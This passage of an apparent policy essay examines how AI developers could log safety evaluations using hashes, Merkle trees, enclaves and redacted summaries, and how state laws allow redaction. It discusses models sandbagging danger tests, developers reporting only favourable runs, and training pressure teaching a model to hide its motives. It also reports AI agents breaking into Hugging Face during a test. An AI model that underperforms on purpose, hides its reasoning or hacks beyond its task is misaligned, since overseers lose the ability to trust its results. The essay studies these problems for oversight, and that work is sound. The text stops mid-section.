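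OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per problem to vary its prompts and check what the other model had memorized. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for at least some problems. Google's model reproduced both for one problem when given only its identification number. OpenAI also found evidence that models did better on problems they had seen, and it stopped reporting scores on the test.

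Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that public tests inevitably stop distinguishing between models, and proposes that independent bodies keep test questions under controlled access.

Larkfield's questions start out secret, whereas the programming problems in OpenAI's audit were public before anyone turned them into a test. Those problems came from 12 public software projects of a kind that many developers use for training. OpenAI recommends that people who publish tests protect them with a password, and that developers filter their training data for canary strings, which are distinctive text that marks test material. A password would do little in a public log that anyone may copy, and canary strings work only if every developer filters for them. Publishing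 all 200 questions would therefore probably spoil the test, even if more slowly than in OpenAI's case.

If the questions in a danger test leak, a model may memorise the answers and seem more dangerous than it is, which might lead Larkfield to add unnecessary safeguards. A developer that knows the questions could also train its model to fail them, making it seem safer than it is. To prevent this, an outside evaluator would have to hide the questions from Larkfield itself, as MLCommons hid its prompts from Google. Larkfield would then have no questions to put in its log, so the evaluator would have to supply that part of the entry.

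The leakage argument applies only to the questions and any transcripts that reveal them, not to the test's name, version, threshold or result. Keeping the questions secret also has a serious drawback, because it makes faults in the test harder to find.

In the same OpenAI audit, experienced engineers examined 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had failed to solve consistently, with at least six engineers reviewing each. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 make up about 16% of the whole set, and the engineers did not examine the problems outside the 138. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. It warned that such faults can distort safety cases, the arguments developers make that a model is safe to release.

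Larkfield's decision would be wrong if six of the 86 answers marked incorrect were actually correct. That is 3% of the test, a far lower error rate than OpenAI found in either set. Without the questions and transcripts, readers of the log could not discover the mistake.

### How an AI entry differs from a certificate

The label hidden in ?.example.com was often exactly what the monitor needed. An AI safety entry contains more kinds of information, and readers need different parts of it for different checks:

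| What a reader wants to check | Fields needed | Strongest reason to withhold them |
|---|---|---|
| Did Larkfield follow its own rule? | Threshold, result, decision | The result may reveal an unreleased model |
| Did it change the rule? | Threshold and date in successive entries | None |
| Did it release the model it tested? | Model identifier | Product plans, until the launch |
| Is the score correct? | Test questions, transcripts | Harm and leakage |
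| Did it try hard enough to draw out the capability? | Methods, transcripts | Harm and trade secrets |
| Do the safeguards work? | Weaknesses found | Harm |

A reader can check whether Larkfield kept its promise without learning anything about viruses, so in this respect redaction should be easier than it was for certificates. But the transcripts are the only direct evidence that the model scored 57%, and Larkfield has a good reason to withhold them. If it does, nobody outside Larkfield can tell whether the score is true.

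An entry should include the threshold's full wording (the second row of the table), because the wording can change and contains no dangerous details. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous actors, and that the August 2026 version covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Someone who read only that a model had not met the threshold would miss this change. Zhu estimates that 75% of the changes traced in safety frameworks weakened or removed a promise, and that developers' own accounts failed to clearly identify 70% of these. Both estimates depend on judgements by Zhu and an AI model, with no second human coder.

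An AI entry is also harder to match to the thing it describes. A browser checks that the certificate it receives is the one the log signed. Larkfield's customers have no similar way to check that the model answering them is the one Larkfield tested, and *Safety cases we can check together* notes that two models with the same name may differ from one day to the next. Schnabl and colleagues designed their system so that an enclave confirms which model produced each reply. Without such a check, the log can prove that Larkfield reported 57% on 4 May, but not that customers are using the model with that score.

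Certificate logs are nearly complete because browsers reject unlogged certificates. Nothing similar would force Larkfield to log every evaluation, so it could run the test on several versions of the model and record only the most reassuring result. Trask and colleagues cite a study in which a developer did this with an ordinary performance test, trying 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking and publishing the best. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting tests, asks developers whether they ran unreported evaluations of earlier versions. It also suggests publishing a hash of the test plan in advance, though a developer could still omit a test whose plan it had never announced.

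Laurie and colleagues expected the parties named in certificates to detect misissuance. A domain owner knows independently what the log entry for a certificate should contain and has a strong reason to check it, but no party to an AI safety entry is in the same position.

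## Entries that publish only a hash

Larkfield, the invented developer, might decide that its virus test is too sensitive to describe in public at all. It could still log the evaluation by publishing a commitment:

```
C = H(r || m)
```

Here m is the full record, from the model identifier to the weaknesses found, r is a secret random 16-byte salt, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. Larkfield signs the 32-byte result, C, and sends it to the log on 4 May. Larkfield keeps m and r so it can open the entry later.

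If the revealed text and salt match C, this exact text existed when the log accepted the entry and nobody has changed it since. This is useful after an accident, when a company has the strongest motive to rewrite its old evaluations. But the text may still be false. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* that an issuer can register a false statement, deliberately or by mistake, and that registration proves only that the issuer produced it. The record may also leave out the important part, or have nothing to do with safety. Until Larkfield opens the entry, readers can't tell that a record exists, because 32 random bytes look exactly like a commitment.

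The salt must have a fixed length. Otherwise Larkfield could log the hash of a salt followed by "not safe to release" and later claim that "not " was the end of the salt and the text was "safe to release", since the hash would be the same.

### Why the salt has to be secret

Safety records are often easy to guess because they follow a template. Suppose Larkfield hashed a short record without a salt. The record gives a yes or no for whether the model reached the threshold, the date within one year, which of 20 standard evaluations Larkfield ran, and a score from 0 to 100. The number of possible records is:

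```
2 × 365 × 20 × 101 = 1,474,600
```

At ten billion hashes a second, the rate assumed earlier for domain labels, a competitor could try them all in about 0.15 milliseconds and learn the score. A secret 128-bit salt prevents this attack, because testing a single guess against every possible salt would take about 10^21 years at the same speed.

Larkfield's full record would be harder to guess, since nobody could guess 1,000 transcripts. This protection would disappear if the transcripts leaked.

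Existing formats leave it to the publisher to add a salt. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Hash Envelope* (Steele, Lasker and Birkholz) defines a standard way to sign a hash in place of a document. The signer must name the hash function and may add the document's file type and location, but there is no field for a salt. A publisher who wants one can put it at the start of the document before hashing.

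Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, proposes logging a hash of every prompt that an AI system receives, and recognises that someone could identify logged prompts by hashing a list of likely ones. To prevent this, the draft suggests restricting access to the log, limiting the rate of queries and keeping entries for a limited time. None of these defences would work in a public log that anyone can copy.

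### What a developer could still do

Just before a release, Larkfield could log two commitments, one to a memo that recommends the release and one to a memo that warns against it. It could later open the first if a regulator asks whether the release was justified, or the second if the model causes harm and the company wants to show that its staff took the risk seriously.

Sequence numbers make this harder. If the entries carry the numbers 41 and 42 in plain text, a reader who sees Larkfield open entry 42 can ask for 41. Larkfield has to sign the number too, because the order of entries in a log may differ from the order in which the issuer made them, as Birkholz and colleagues caution. The visible part should also name the model and the kind of record. But the log's operator can't see whether a hidden memo matches its label, and Larkfield could put the second memo in another log. Readers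 therefore have to agree to accept numbers from only one log, and insist that Larkfield eventually open the entry for every number in it.

An omitted evaluation leaves no gap in the numbers, since Larkfield numbers only what it logs. *Evaluation Cards* suggested publishing a hash of the test plan in advance, so that each planned test needs a result. Kamimura applies a similar idea to refusals. The AI system logs each attempt before its safety check begins and then logs exactly one outcome, so an auditor can check a simple sum:

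```
attempts = refusals + generated outputs + errors
```

Kamimura was responding to an incident in January 2026. According to the draft, the AI system Grok generated millions of harmful images while its provider claimed that moderation was working. An attempt without an outcome would show an auditor that something was missing or unfinished. Kamimura acknowledges that the sum can't reveal an attempt the system never logged, and the draft lists no known implementation outside the organisation behind it. Larkfield could evade an announced test plan in the same way, by running the tests privately, then announcing only those it expected the model to pass. It could also record an awkward run as a technical failure.

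A commitment lets others detect if Larkfield later changes a record, but it doesn't ensure that the record is precise. If entry 41 turns out to contain only "we tested the model and found no serious problems", Larkfield has still honored the commitment. The log's rules can require fixed fields, such as those in the invented entry, but nobody else can check whether a hidden record includes them until Larkfield reveals it.

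Larkfield might also lose the salt, or claim to have lost it. Nobody could then match even a complete and honest record to C. The record must also be preserved exactly, since changing one line break changes the hash. Larkfield could derive all its salts from a single master key and keep several copies of the key, but anyone who stole it could test guesses against every entry. Depositing copies outside the company would protect better against accidents. Because outsiders can't distinguish a lost salt from a hidden one, the rules should treat both as a refusal to open the entry.

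To discourage refusals, each entry can state the date by which Larkfield must open it, so anyone can list the overdue entries. But a company with something bad to hide may still prefer to be late, unless somebody can make delay worse for it than disclosure.

### Opening one field at a time

With a single commitment, Larkfield has to reveal the whole record or nothing. It can't prove its score without also publishing the virus questions. It can avoid this by committing to each field separately and joining the commitments in a Merkle tree. Here is the tree for four of the fields:

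```
                   root
               /          \
           h12              h34
          /   \            /    \
        h1     h2        h3      h4
        |      |         |       |
  threshold  result  questions  transcripts
```

Each value in the bottom row is a commitment with its own salt. The commitment to the result is h2 = H(r2 || "result: 114 of 200"). Only the root goes into the log. To reveal the threshold and the result, Larkfield publishes those two fields, their salts and h34. A reader rebuilds the root from these, as in a certificate log, and compares it with the logged one. The salts for the questions and transcripts stay secret, so h34 reveals nothing about the questions or transcripts.

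If all the fields shared one salt, publishing it with the threshold would let readers find the result by trying all 201 possible values. Including the field's name in the hash stops Larkfield from presenting the 60% threshold as the score. The log's rules must also specify which fields Larkfield has to open together. Otherwise it could publish a low-sounding score and keep the threshold hidden.

The tree is most useful for long fields. If Larkfield commits separately to each of the 200 questions, along with its replies and mark, it can open any one by supplying eight hashes. After Larkfield has logged the root, an inspector could choose questions at random and check their marks.

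Suppose the model answered 120 questions correctly, which reaches the threshold, but Larkfield altered six marks to report 114. A sample of 20 questions would include at least one altered mark about 47% of the time. The inspector would need 80 questions to raise this to 96%. If the true score had been 160, Larkfield would have had to alter 46 marks, and a sample of 20 would catch it more than 99% of the time. A small sample can therefore expose a large fraud, but in a close case the inspector has to see much of a test that is supposed to stay secret. Sampling also finds only wrong marks, so it would not reveal whether Larkfield had invented the replies.

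### Logs that already store hashes

Hash-only entries are routine in software. Sigstore, which provides tools for signing programs, runs a public log called Rekor. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains that the log exists to stop anyone from producing a signature and then hiding it. When a developer signs a file, the signing tool sends Rekor the file's hash and the signature but not the file. Anyone who downloads the file can hash it and check the log for a matching entry.

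Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a redesigned log with two types of entry, one for files and one for attestations (signed statements about a file, such as how it was built). The new log does not store the attestations, so publishers have to keep them alongside their files. Publishers also have to keep the proof of inclusion that the log's server returns. Sigstore later changed the system so that signing tools send only a hash of an attestation. It also dropped its plan to make the new version the default on its public log, because the switch would disrupt client software, which the coming move to quantum-resistant cryptography will disrupt again. The new version still runs in production for those who choose it.

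Rekor's success is only limited evidence that hash-only entries would work for AI safety logs. Anyone who installs a program already has the file and can check its hash immediately, but readers of Larkfield's log have nothing to hash until the company reveals the entry's contents.

Birkholz and colleagues wrote the architecture for SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), an IETF project that extends CT's approach to signed statements about any product. An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a log operator. The operator checks the signature, applies rules it has published in the log, adds the statement and returns a receipt that proves the statement is in the log. If a statement is too large or sensitive to send, the issuer can sign a hash of it instead. The operator can also set up the log to hold only hashes.

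Such a log still reveals some information. Birkholz and colleagues note that someone who compares it with related storage systems could work out the order in which an issuer built, signed and uploaded its products. A burst of entries from Larkfield would suggest that a release was near.

They also accept that issuers may log only some of their statements, and advise readers to reject any statement without a receipt. A buyer can refuse a program that has no receipt, but readers can't reject a bad evaluation that Larkfield never mentions.

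The uses of SCITT for AI are still proposals. Besides Kamimura's draft, an individual draft submitted to the IETF defines statements for records under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which covers the disclosure of AI-generated content.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Larkfield could also use a zero-knowledge proof to prove something about the hidden record. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains how these proofs work. The prover has a public statement, x, and private evidence for it, w, called the witness. A fixed relation R defines what counts as valid evidence, and the prover shows that (x, w) belongs to R without revealing w. An honest prover can always convince the verifier, a prover without valid evidence can't, and the verifier learns only that such evidence exists.

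The simplest statement Larkfield could prove is that the record behind C gives a result below the threshold. The witness would be the record and its salt. Proving this requires little more than a hash and a comparison, but it establishes only that Larkfield recorded such a result.

A more useful statement would name the hash of the model's files, a commitment to the test questions and a score of 114. The witness would be the files, the questions and the salts, and the relation would require that the model scores 114 when run on those questions. Larkfield could not satisfy this relation with invented replies. Such a proof is difficult because it has to cover every step of the model's calculations.

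Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, measured the cost for small models. In their system, the developer publishes commitments to its training data and to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. It adds a proof that training on this data gave these weights. An outsider then submits a question in the form of a function of the data and weights, and the developer returns the answer with a second proof. The team tried several audits on a film recommender and an image classifier:

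| Question | Cost |
|---|---|
| How highly does the recommender rank a given film, to within 5 percentage points? | $0.42 |
| The same, to within 1 point | $10.59 |
| Do any of 1,020 training images closely resemble a copyright holder's image? | $108 |
| How would the recommendations change if the developer had trained on different inputs? | $8,456 |

They compared the last figure with the $13 million that a large American company pays on average for a financial audit. The comparison favors the method because the recommender was tiny. Checking a proof took about 10 milliseconds, but creating one for a single training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision. The system also reveals the model's architecture and can't detect tampering with the training data before training.

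Later work has not made such proofs practical for large language models. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still calls them "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of parameters. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, says researchers are only beginning to build prototypes for proofs of training. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge audits for occasional checks requested by someone who will trust only cryptography, and protected hardware when the parties are willing to trust the chip. Larkfield would have to use protected hardware for a frontier model.

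### Protected hardware

"Attestable Audits", by Schnabl and colleagues, replaces the mathematical proof with a secure enclave, whose chip signs the score using a secret key that nobody can extract. Before the test, the chip also signs a hash of the software loaded in the enclave, and the developer and the auditor check this signature before they send in their files. The software is public, so anyone can rebuild it and confirm that its hash matches the signed one.

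Larkfield's 1,000 replies would cost about $29 on the prototype if they averaged 500 tokens, so price is a minor obstacle. At that length, they would also take about three days, because the enclave produced fewer than two tokens a second. The newer chips that Trask and colleagues tested have largely solved the speed problem.

A more serious weakness was that the prototype's memory could hold only a compressed copy of the model. The copy in the enclave scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on a graphics chip, although a difference in how much text each could process also contributed to the gap. The enclave can certify that a compressed model comes from a particular original, but not that the two are equally capable. Larkfield's score was only three points below its threshold, so with a gap as large as the prototype's, the released model could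 be above the threshold without the test showing it.

Everyone also has to trust the maker of the hardware, in this case Amazon, and researchers have found attacks on several kinds of enclave. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from different makers, so that readers can choose which signature to believe. But breaking any one of the enclaves would then be enough to leak the model or the questions.

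A genuine signature leaves much of the evaluation unproved. The enclave releases only one overall score, so outsiders can't look for errors in the questions or the marking. They also can't tell whether the test measures the danger it is meant to, or whether Larkfield tried hard enough to draw out the capability. A model that deliberately underperformed would receive a valid certificate for its low score. Larkfield could also publish only the best of several runs, unless the auditor controlled which runs took place.

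However, the certificate puts the score in the log in readable form. Once Larkfield has published the score, it has little reason to publish the threshold and the decision only as a hash.

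## Entries that publish a redacted summary

Readers need Larkfield's score to tell whether it kept its promise, but they don't need the virus questions. Larkfield could therefore publish a redacted summary, a readable entry that leaves out parts of the full record. The entry lists each omission and the reason for it. It also includes a commitment to the full record, so that anyone with access to the original can check that the summary came from it.

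### Checking a summary against the record

Larkfield could build the same tree of separately salted fields as for a hash-only entry, but publish the readable fields and their salts at once. For each hidden part it would publish the hash, a description of what is missing and a reason. Part of the entry might look like this:

```
Threshold     60% correct; special safeguards before release if reached
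Result        114 of 200 (57%)
Decision      Release with standard safeguards
Questions     [removed: 200 questions with answers; public safety]
Transcripts   [removed: 1,000 replies with marks; public safety]
Methods       Model trained not to refuse, search tool, five attempts
              [removed: 4 pages of specialists' prompts; trade secret]
Weaknesses    One way past the safety filter, 3 of 50 attempts
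              [removed: the wording; public safety]
```

If the root a reader rebuilds from this entry matches the one in the log, Larkfield copied the visible text from the record it had committed to. If the log's rules fix the list of fields, Larkfield also can't drop a field without leaving a gap. If only part of a field is public, Larkfield has to commit to the public and redacted parts separately.

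This check works only for copied text. The line about the safety filter might be Larkfield's own summary of a ten-page memo, and no hash can show whether a paraphrase is fair. To judge that, an auditor would need the full record and all the salts. The auditor would first rebuild the root to confirm that Larkfield has not handed over a milder record, and then compare the summary with the record. A computer can rebuild the root in a moment, but the comparison takes judgement and possibly weeks of work.

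### What the law lets developers remove

Three US states have passed laws that require frontier developers to publish safety documents and allow them to redact some of the content. The laws rely on the developer to keep the unredacted original, rather than on a cryptographic commitment to it.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they identify, reduce and govern catastrophic risks (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). When these developers release a model, they must also summarise their assessments of those risks and the results. According to the law firm ZwillGen, they may make redactions to these documents that are "necessary" to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

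New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* lists the same four grounds for redaction and adds a fifth, compliance with federal or state law. The developer must describe the character of its redactions and justify them in the published version. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' duties on frameworks and reports as identical, which implies that developers in California must also explain their redactions.

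Illinois added an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that neither of the other states requires one. An earlier version of the RAISE Act did, and developers would have published a redacted summary of the audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The final law dropped it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

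| Law | Document | Permitted reasons for removal | How long the developer keeps the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework and model reports | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | Five years, if its duties match New York's |
| New York, RAISE Act | Framework and model reports | The same, and compliance with other laws | Five years |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Audit report | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public and national security | As long as the model is deployed, plus five years |

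The Illinois grounds come from McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which the firm wrote before the governor signed the bill.

Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers who sign send their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office. They publish summarised versions only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

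Under all these rules, the developer decides what to remove. The state laws limit the reasons it can give, but "trade secrets" is broad enough to cover much of an evaluation, and the public cannot check whether the removed text fits the stated reason. Illinois officials may be unable to check either. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the developer sends them a redacted copy of the audit report, but Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) mentions redaction only for the published copy. If Latham & Watkins are right, officials would have to use other powers to see the removed text.

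If Larkfield 3 stayed in use for six years, a five-year retention rule could let the company discard the transcripts while customers were still using the model. Illinois's rule avoids this. A log's retention rule would have to cover the salts as well as the records.

### Letting an outsider read the full text

Anthropic has come closest to this scheme, though without the commitment. In October 2025 it published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which assesses the danger that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that this risk was very low but not fully negligible for the company's deployed models. Anthropic gave both the full text and the planned public version to METR, an institute that evaluates frontier models, and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions.

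METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considered how much Anthropic had redacted, whether its stated reasons were sound, how its interests weighed against the public's, and whether any redaction affected METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions were small, and Anthropic marked each one where it occurred. They concerned how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. METR agreed that these details would plausibly help competitors.

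Some of the removed details affected METR's assessment, including how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in capability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, and between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR asked for a summary of these details, and Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that takes better methods into account. The public still doesn't have the estimate, but it knows that METR relied on it. METR could not directly verify the estimate.

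METR also went beyond the text of the report by sending Anthropic a checklist of assumptions, including that training had not put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to hide its motives. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that its answer might be wrong, and revised parts of the report. Comparing the public text with the full text would not have revealed the problem, because both needed correcting.

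METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist. To test them, it sought interviews with employees who had not seen the answers, but managed only one before publishing. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's. The LessWrong post *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* praised the redaction scheme and suggested that such interviews could reassure people who fear that developers lie about their testing. One interview provides little reassurance, but the scheme did let outsiders correct a mistake without any training secrets being published.

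OpenAI set tighter terms after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a hacking test in July 2026. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI research group, spent six days at OpenAI. They received:

- about 1,300 transcripts with the models' unedited reasoning;
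- a copy of the message board on which the agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files;
- access to OpenAI researchers, nine of whom they spoke with in some depth.

They could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had also closed to its own researchers.

The investigators were free to describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. Their private report contained more than 100 extracts from the models' reasoning. OpenAI let them publish only 30 verbatim, so they paraphrased some of the rest and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. They also noted where OpenAI had removed figures or details about the main model's training. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

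A reader who trusts METR learns from this statement that no important deletion is hidden. Sato, who works at METR, gave a fuller account of the redactions in an earlier METR report involving OpenAI. The redacted material included details of a checklist, some longer extracts of reasoning and background on an interim report. A log could require every entry to include an account like this, which describes the missing material without revealing it.

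The investigation also changed the public account of the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts the 700 agents in METR's findings with the one or two previously reported. The outside investigators were only partly responsible for the change, because Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already disclosed the agents' message board at a conference three weeks earlier.

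### Removing too much

Over-redaction means withholding more than the stated reason requires. Larkfield might remove its whole methods field as a trade secret when only four pages of prompts were valuable. Readers would see a legitimate reason but couldn't check whether it justified removing the whole field.

An outside reviewer can check the reasons given for redactions. In spring 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* examined five redactions in a report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had attributed four of them to intellectual property, but one of those passages contained none, although METR accepted that it was commercially sensitive. The fifth was attributed to public safety, and METR thought Anthropic should also have cited its own operational security. METR found that publishing any of the passages in full would have done Anthropic some harm and given the public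 little information, but that Anthropic could have released part of one with little harm.

These faults are small, which suggests that Anthropic did not abuse redaction in this report. But the label alone is weak evidence, because only someone who had read the passages could tell that one label was inaccurate and one removal was slightly too long.

Information that never enters the document is harder to deal with because it leaves no mark. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR about Opus 4.6, and some of the answers did not appear in the company's report. For instance, an automated scan for training tasks that reward a model for seeking power had failed on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic also told METR that its experiments on how well the model could carry out a hidden side task had methodological problems. The model's true performance was probably lower than reported. This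 slightly reduced METR's worry about the model but led METR to expect more undetected faults in the report's other experiments.

METR published both facts but did not review whether each private answer should have been in the report. If Larkfield left a failed scan out of its full record, the redacted summary would still match the commitment. The log's rules would have to require Larkfield to fill in a field for known faults in the evaluation, even if the answer is "none". Larkfield could lie in that field, but the false statement would be on record.

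An agreement to limit an investigation's scope can have the same effect as a redaction. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the Hugging Face attack, covering 26 June to 13 July. They left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Yet OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the safeguards on its released products would have detected the incident. METR thought one set of these safeguards, the filters for hacking requests, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it had no mandate to test this.

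The choice of documents also mattered. On their first visit, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a broader set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. As a result, they significantly expanded and revised their report. An auditor of Larkfield's log should therefore choose which records to inspect, or at least know how Larkfield chose them.

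Several commenters on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected to these terms. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI had editorial control and could refuse access next time. Another replied that OpenAI had at least let the investigators return for more data. The first criticism goes too far, since the investigators published unflattering findings and listed the topics they had not covered, but OpenAI could indeed have refused them access altogether.

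### True sentences that mislead

Suppose Larkfield replaced its fields with this summary:

> Larkfield 3 scored below our threshold on an established virus test. Specialists worked to draw out its full ability. Our safety filter stopped 94% of attempts that used the most effective wording we found.

Every sentence agrees with the full record. But the first conceals how narrowly the model missed the threshold. The third makes the filter seem stronger than it is, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent 6% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is:

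```
1 − 0.94^50 ≈ 0.95
```

An auditor who checked the summary one sentence at a time would find no error.

A real example comes from the Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic wanted to rule out that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months if the company improved the tools around it. It based its judgement mainly on a staff survey, in which "0 of 16 participants" believed the model could do so. METR pointed out that this phrase somewhat overstated the results. Three of the 16 had originally called it likely and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR could not tell how much pressure the follow-up had put on them.

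The sentence was true, since the final count was zero, but a reader would draw a different conclusion from "five of 16 said yes at first, then changed their minds". METR could point this out publicly because Anthropic had published the original answers in a longer document about the model. Publishing the underlying numbers somewhere was better protection than any check on the wording.

A summary's conclusion can also be right even when its evidence is too weak to support it. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on models automating research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found that the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this. METR's agreement rested partly on later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

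An auditor therefore has to determine, beyond the accuracy of each sentence, whether somebody who read only the summary would reach the same conclusion, with the same confidence, as somebody who read everything. The auditor should publish the answer next to Larkfield's entry. A summary that gives numbers, such as "57%, plus or minus seven points, against a threshold of 60%", is also less likely to mislead than one that gives only "below our threshold".

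### Would staff write less candidly?

Developers can reply that staff would write less honestly if the full text were public. An engineer who expects reporters and lawyers to read a memo may not write "I think this filter is useless". Staff might use vaguer language or discuss problems only by telephone, and then auditors would also learn less. Publishing only a redacted summary would keep the full text from the public, so staff could still write frankly.

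This is plausible, but the cases above give only indirect evidence for it. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. They wrote that this concern had influenced some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions. But they were outsiders who depended on companies for access, not employees describing their own work.

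If the five employees who changed their staff survey answers did so because of the follow-up, the pressure came from their employer, not the public. Keeping the original answers secret would have protected the company more than the employees. Outside scrutiny made the report more accurate when METR questioned Anthropic about training pressure.

None of this shows how much candour a developer would lose by publishing full records. The loss would probably be greatest for personal opinions and early doubts, so there is a reasonable case for removing names and informal discussion. Larkfield could still report that two of its five reviewers had opposed the release and summarise their reasons. Protecting candour doesn't justify hiding the score of 114 correct answers out of 200, because the score is not an opinion.

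Redaction may also protect candour less than developers hope. Larkfield can't rewrite a memo undetected after committing to it, and a court may order the company to produce it. A nervous engineer might therefore write cautiously even if the public never sees the text.

### The fields that have to stay

In the certificate debate, Sleevi's third option required every CA to leave at least the registered domain and one more label visible, whatever its reasons for redacting. An AI safety log needs a similar minimum. Otherwise, a developer could cite a permitted ground for redaction and remove the fields that show whether it kept its promise.

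California's legislators considered something close to this. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments to an earlier draft of SB 53 would have made developers include capability thresholds in their reports, disclose when a model exceeded one, and document what they did in response. For Larkfield's entry, the minimum would be:

| Field | What has to remain | What readers could not tell without it |
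|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | A hash of the files and a name, or a code name that Larkfield links to the product at release | Which model the result describes |
| Date | The day of the evaluation | Whether it came before the decision |
| Evaluation and version | Name and version number | Whether two results are comparable |
| Threshold | The full wording, including what Larkfield promised to do | What the promise was, and whether it has changed |
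| Result | The score, number of questions, margin of error and any earlier figure it replaced | Whether the model reached the threshold, and how narrowly it missed |
| Test conditions | Number of attempts, tools, and whether the model could refuse | Whether the score fits the threshold's terms |
| Decision | What Larkfield did, and any exception to its rule | Whether it kept its promise |
| Signatory | Job title | Who is responsible |

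The test conditions belong on the list because a score depends on them. A model may score much higher with five attempts at each question than with one. Readers need to know if the threshold assumes five attempts but Larkfield reports a score based on one.

For everything else, Larkfield would have to state that the material exists, describe it, give a reason for removing it and include it in the commitment. It could then withhold the test questions, transcripts, specialists' prompts and the wording that defeats its filter. The log's server could reject an entry with a missing field, but it couldn't check whether the contents were true.

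A fixed minimum settles the scope, but not whose permission Larkfield needs for the other removals. For certificates, the domain's owner was the obvious person to ask, and Ayer's proposed DNS record would have let the owner answer. A safety record has no equivalent owner. Larkfield's own consent means little, because Larkfield benefits from each removal while the people its model might harm bear the risk.

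Someone who has read the removed text should therefore sign for each removal. METR has done something similar, but Anthropic had the power to veto METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report. METR said that the process was still a pilot and that it wanted to limit such control to redactions in future. Illinois's auditors will be somewhat more independent. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that payment cannot depend on the result. The developer will still hire the auditor, which gives it some influence over who signs.

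The test questions need a separate rule. If an outside body wrote them and kept them from Larkfield, that body should decide who may see them.

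## Entries whose details are published later

Some of the material that Larkfield would remove from a summary needs to stay secret only for a while. Wording that gets past its safety filter does little harm once engineers have fixed the filter, and a model's name is public after launch. With delayed disclosure, Larkfield could publish immediately that a record exists and publish its details after a set time or event.

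Suppose one of Larkfield's AI agents breaks into a government agency's website during training. Larkfield finds out seven weeks later and logs this entry the next day:

```
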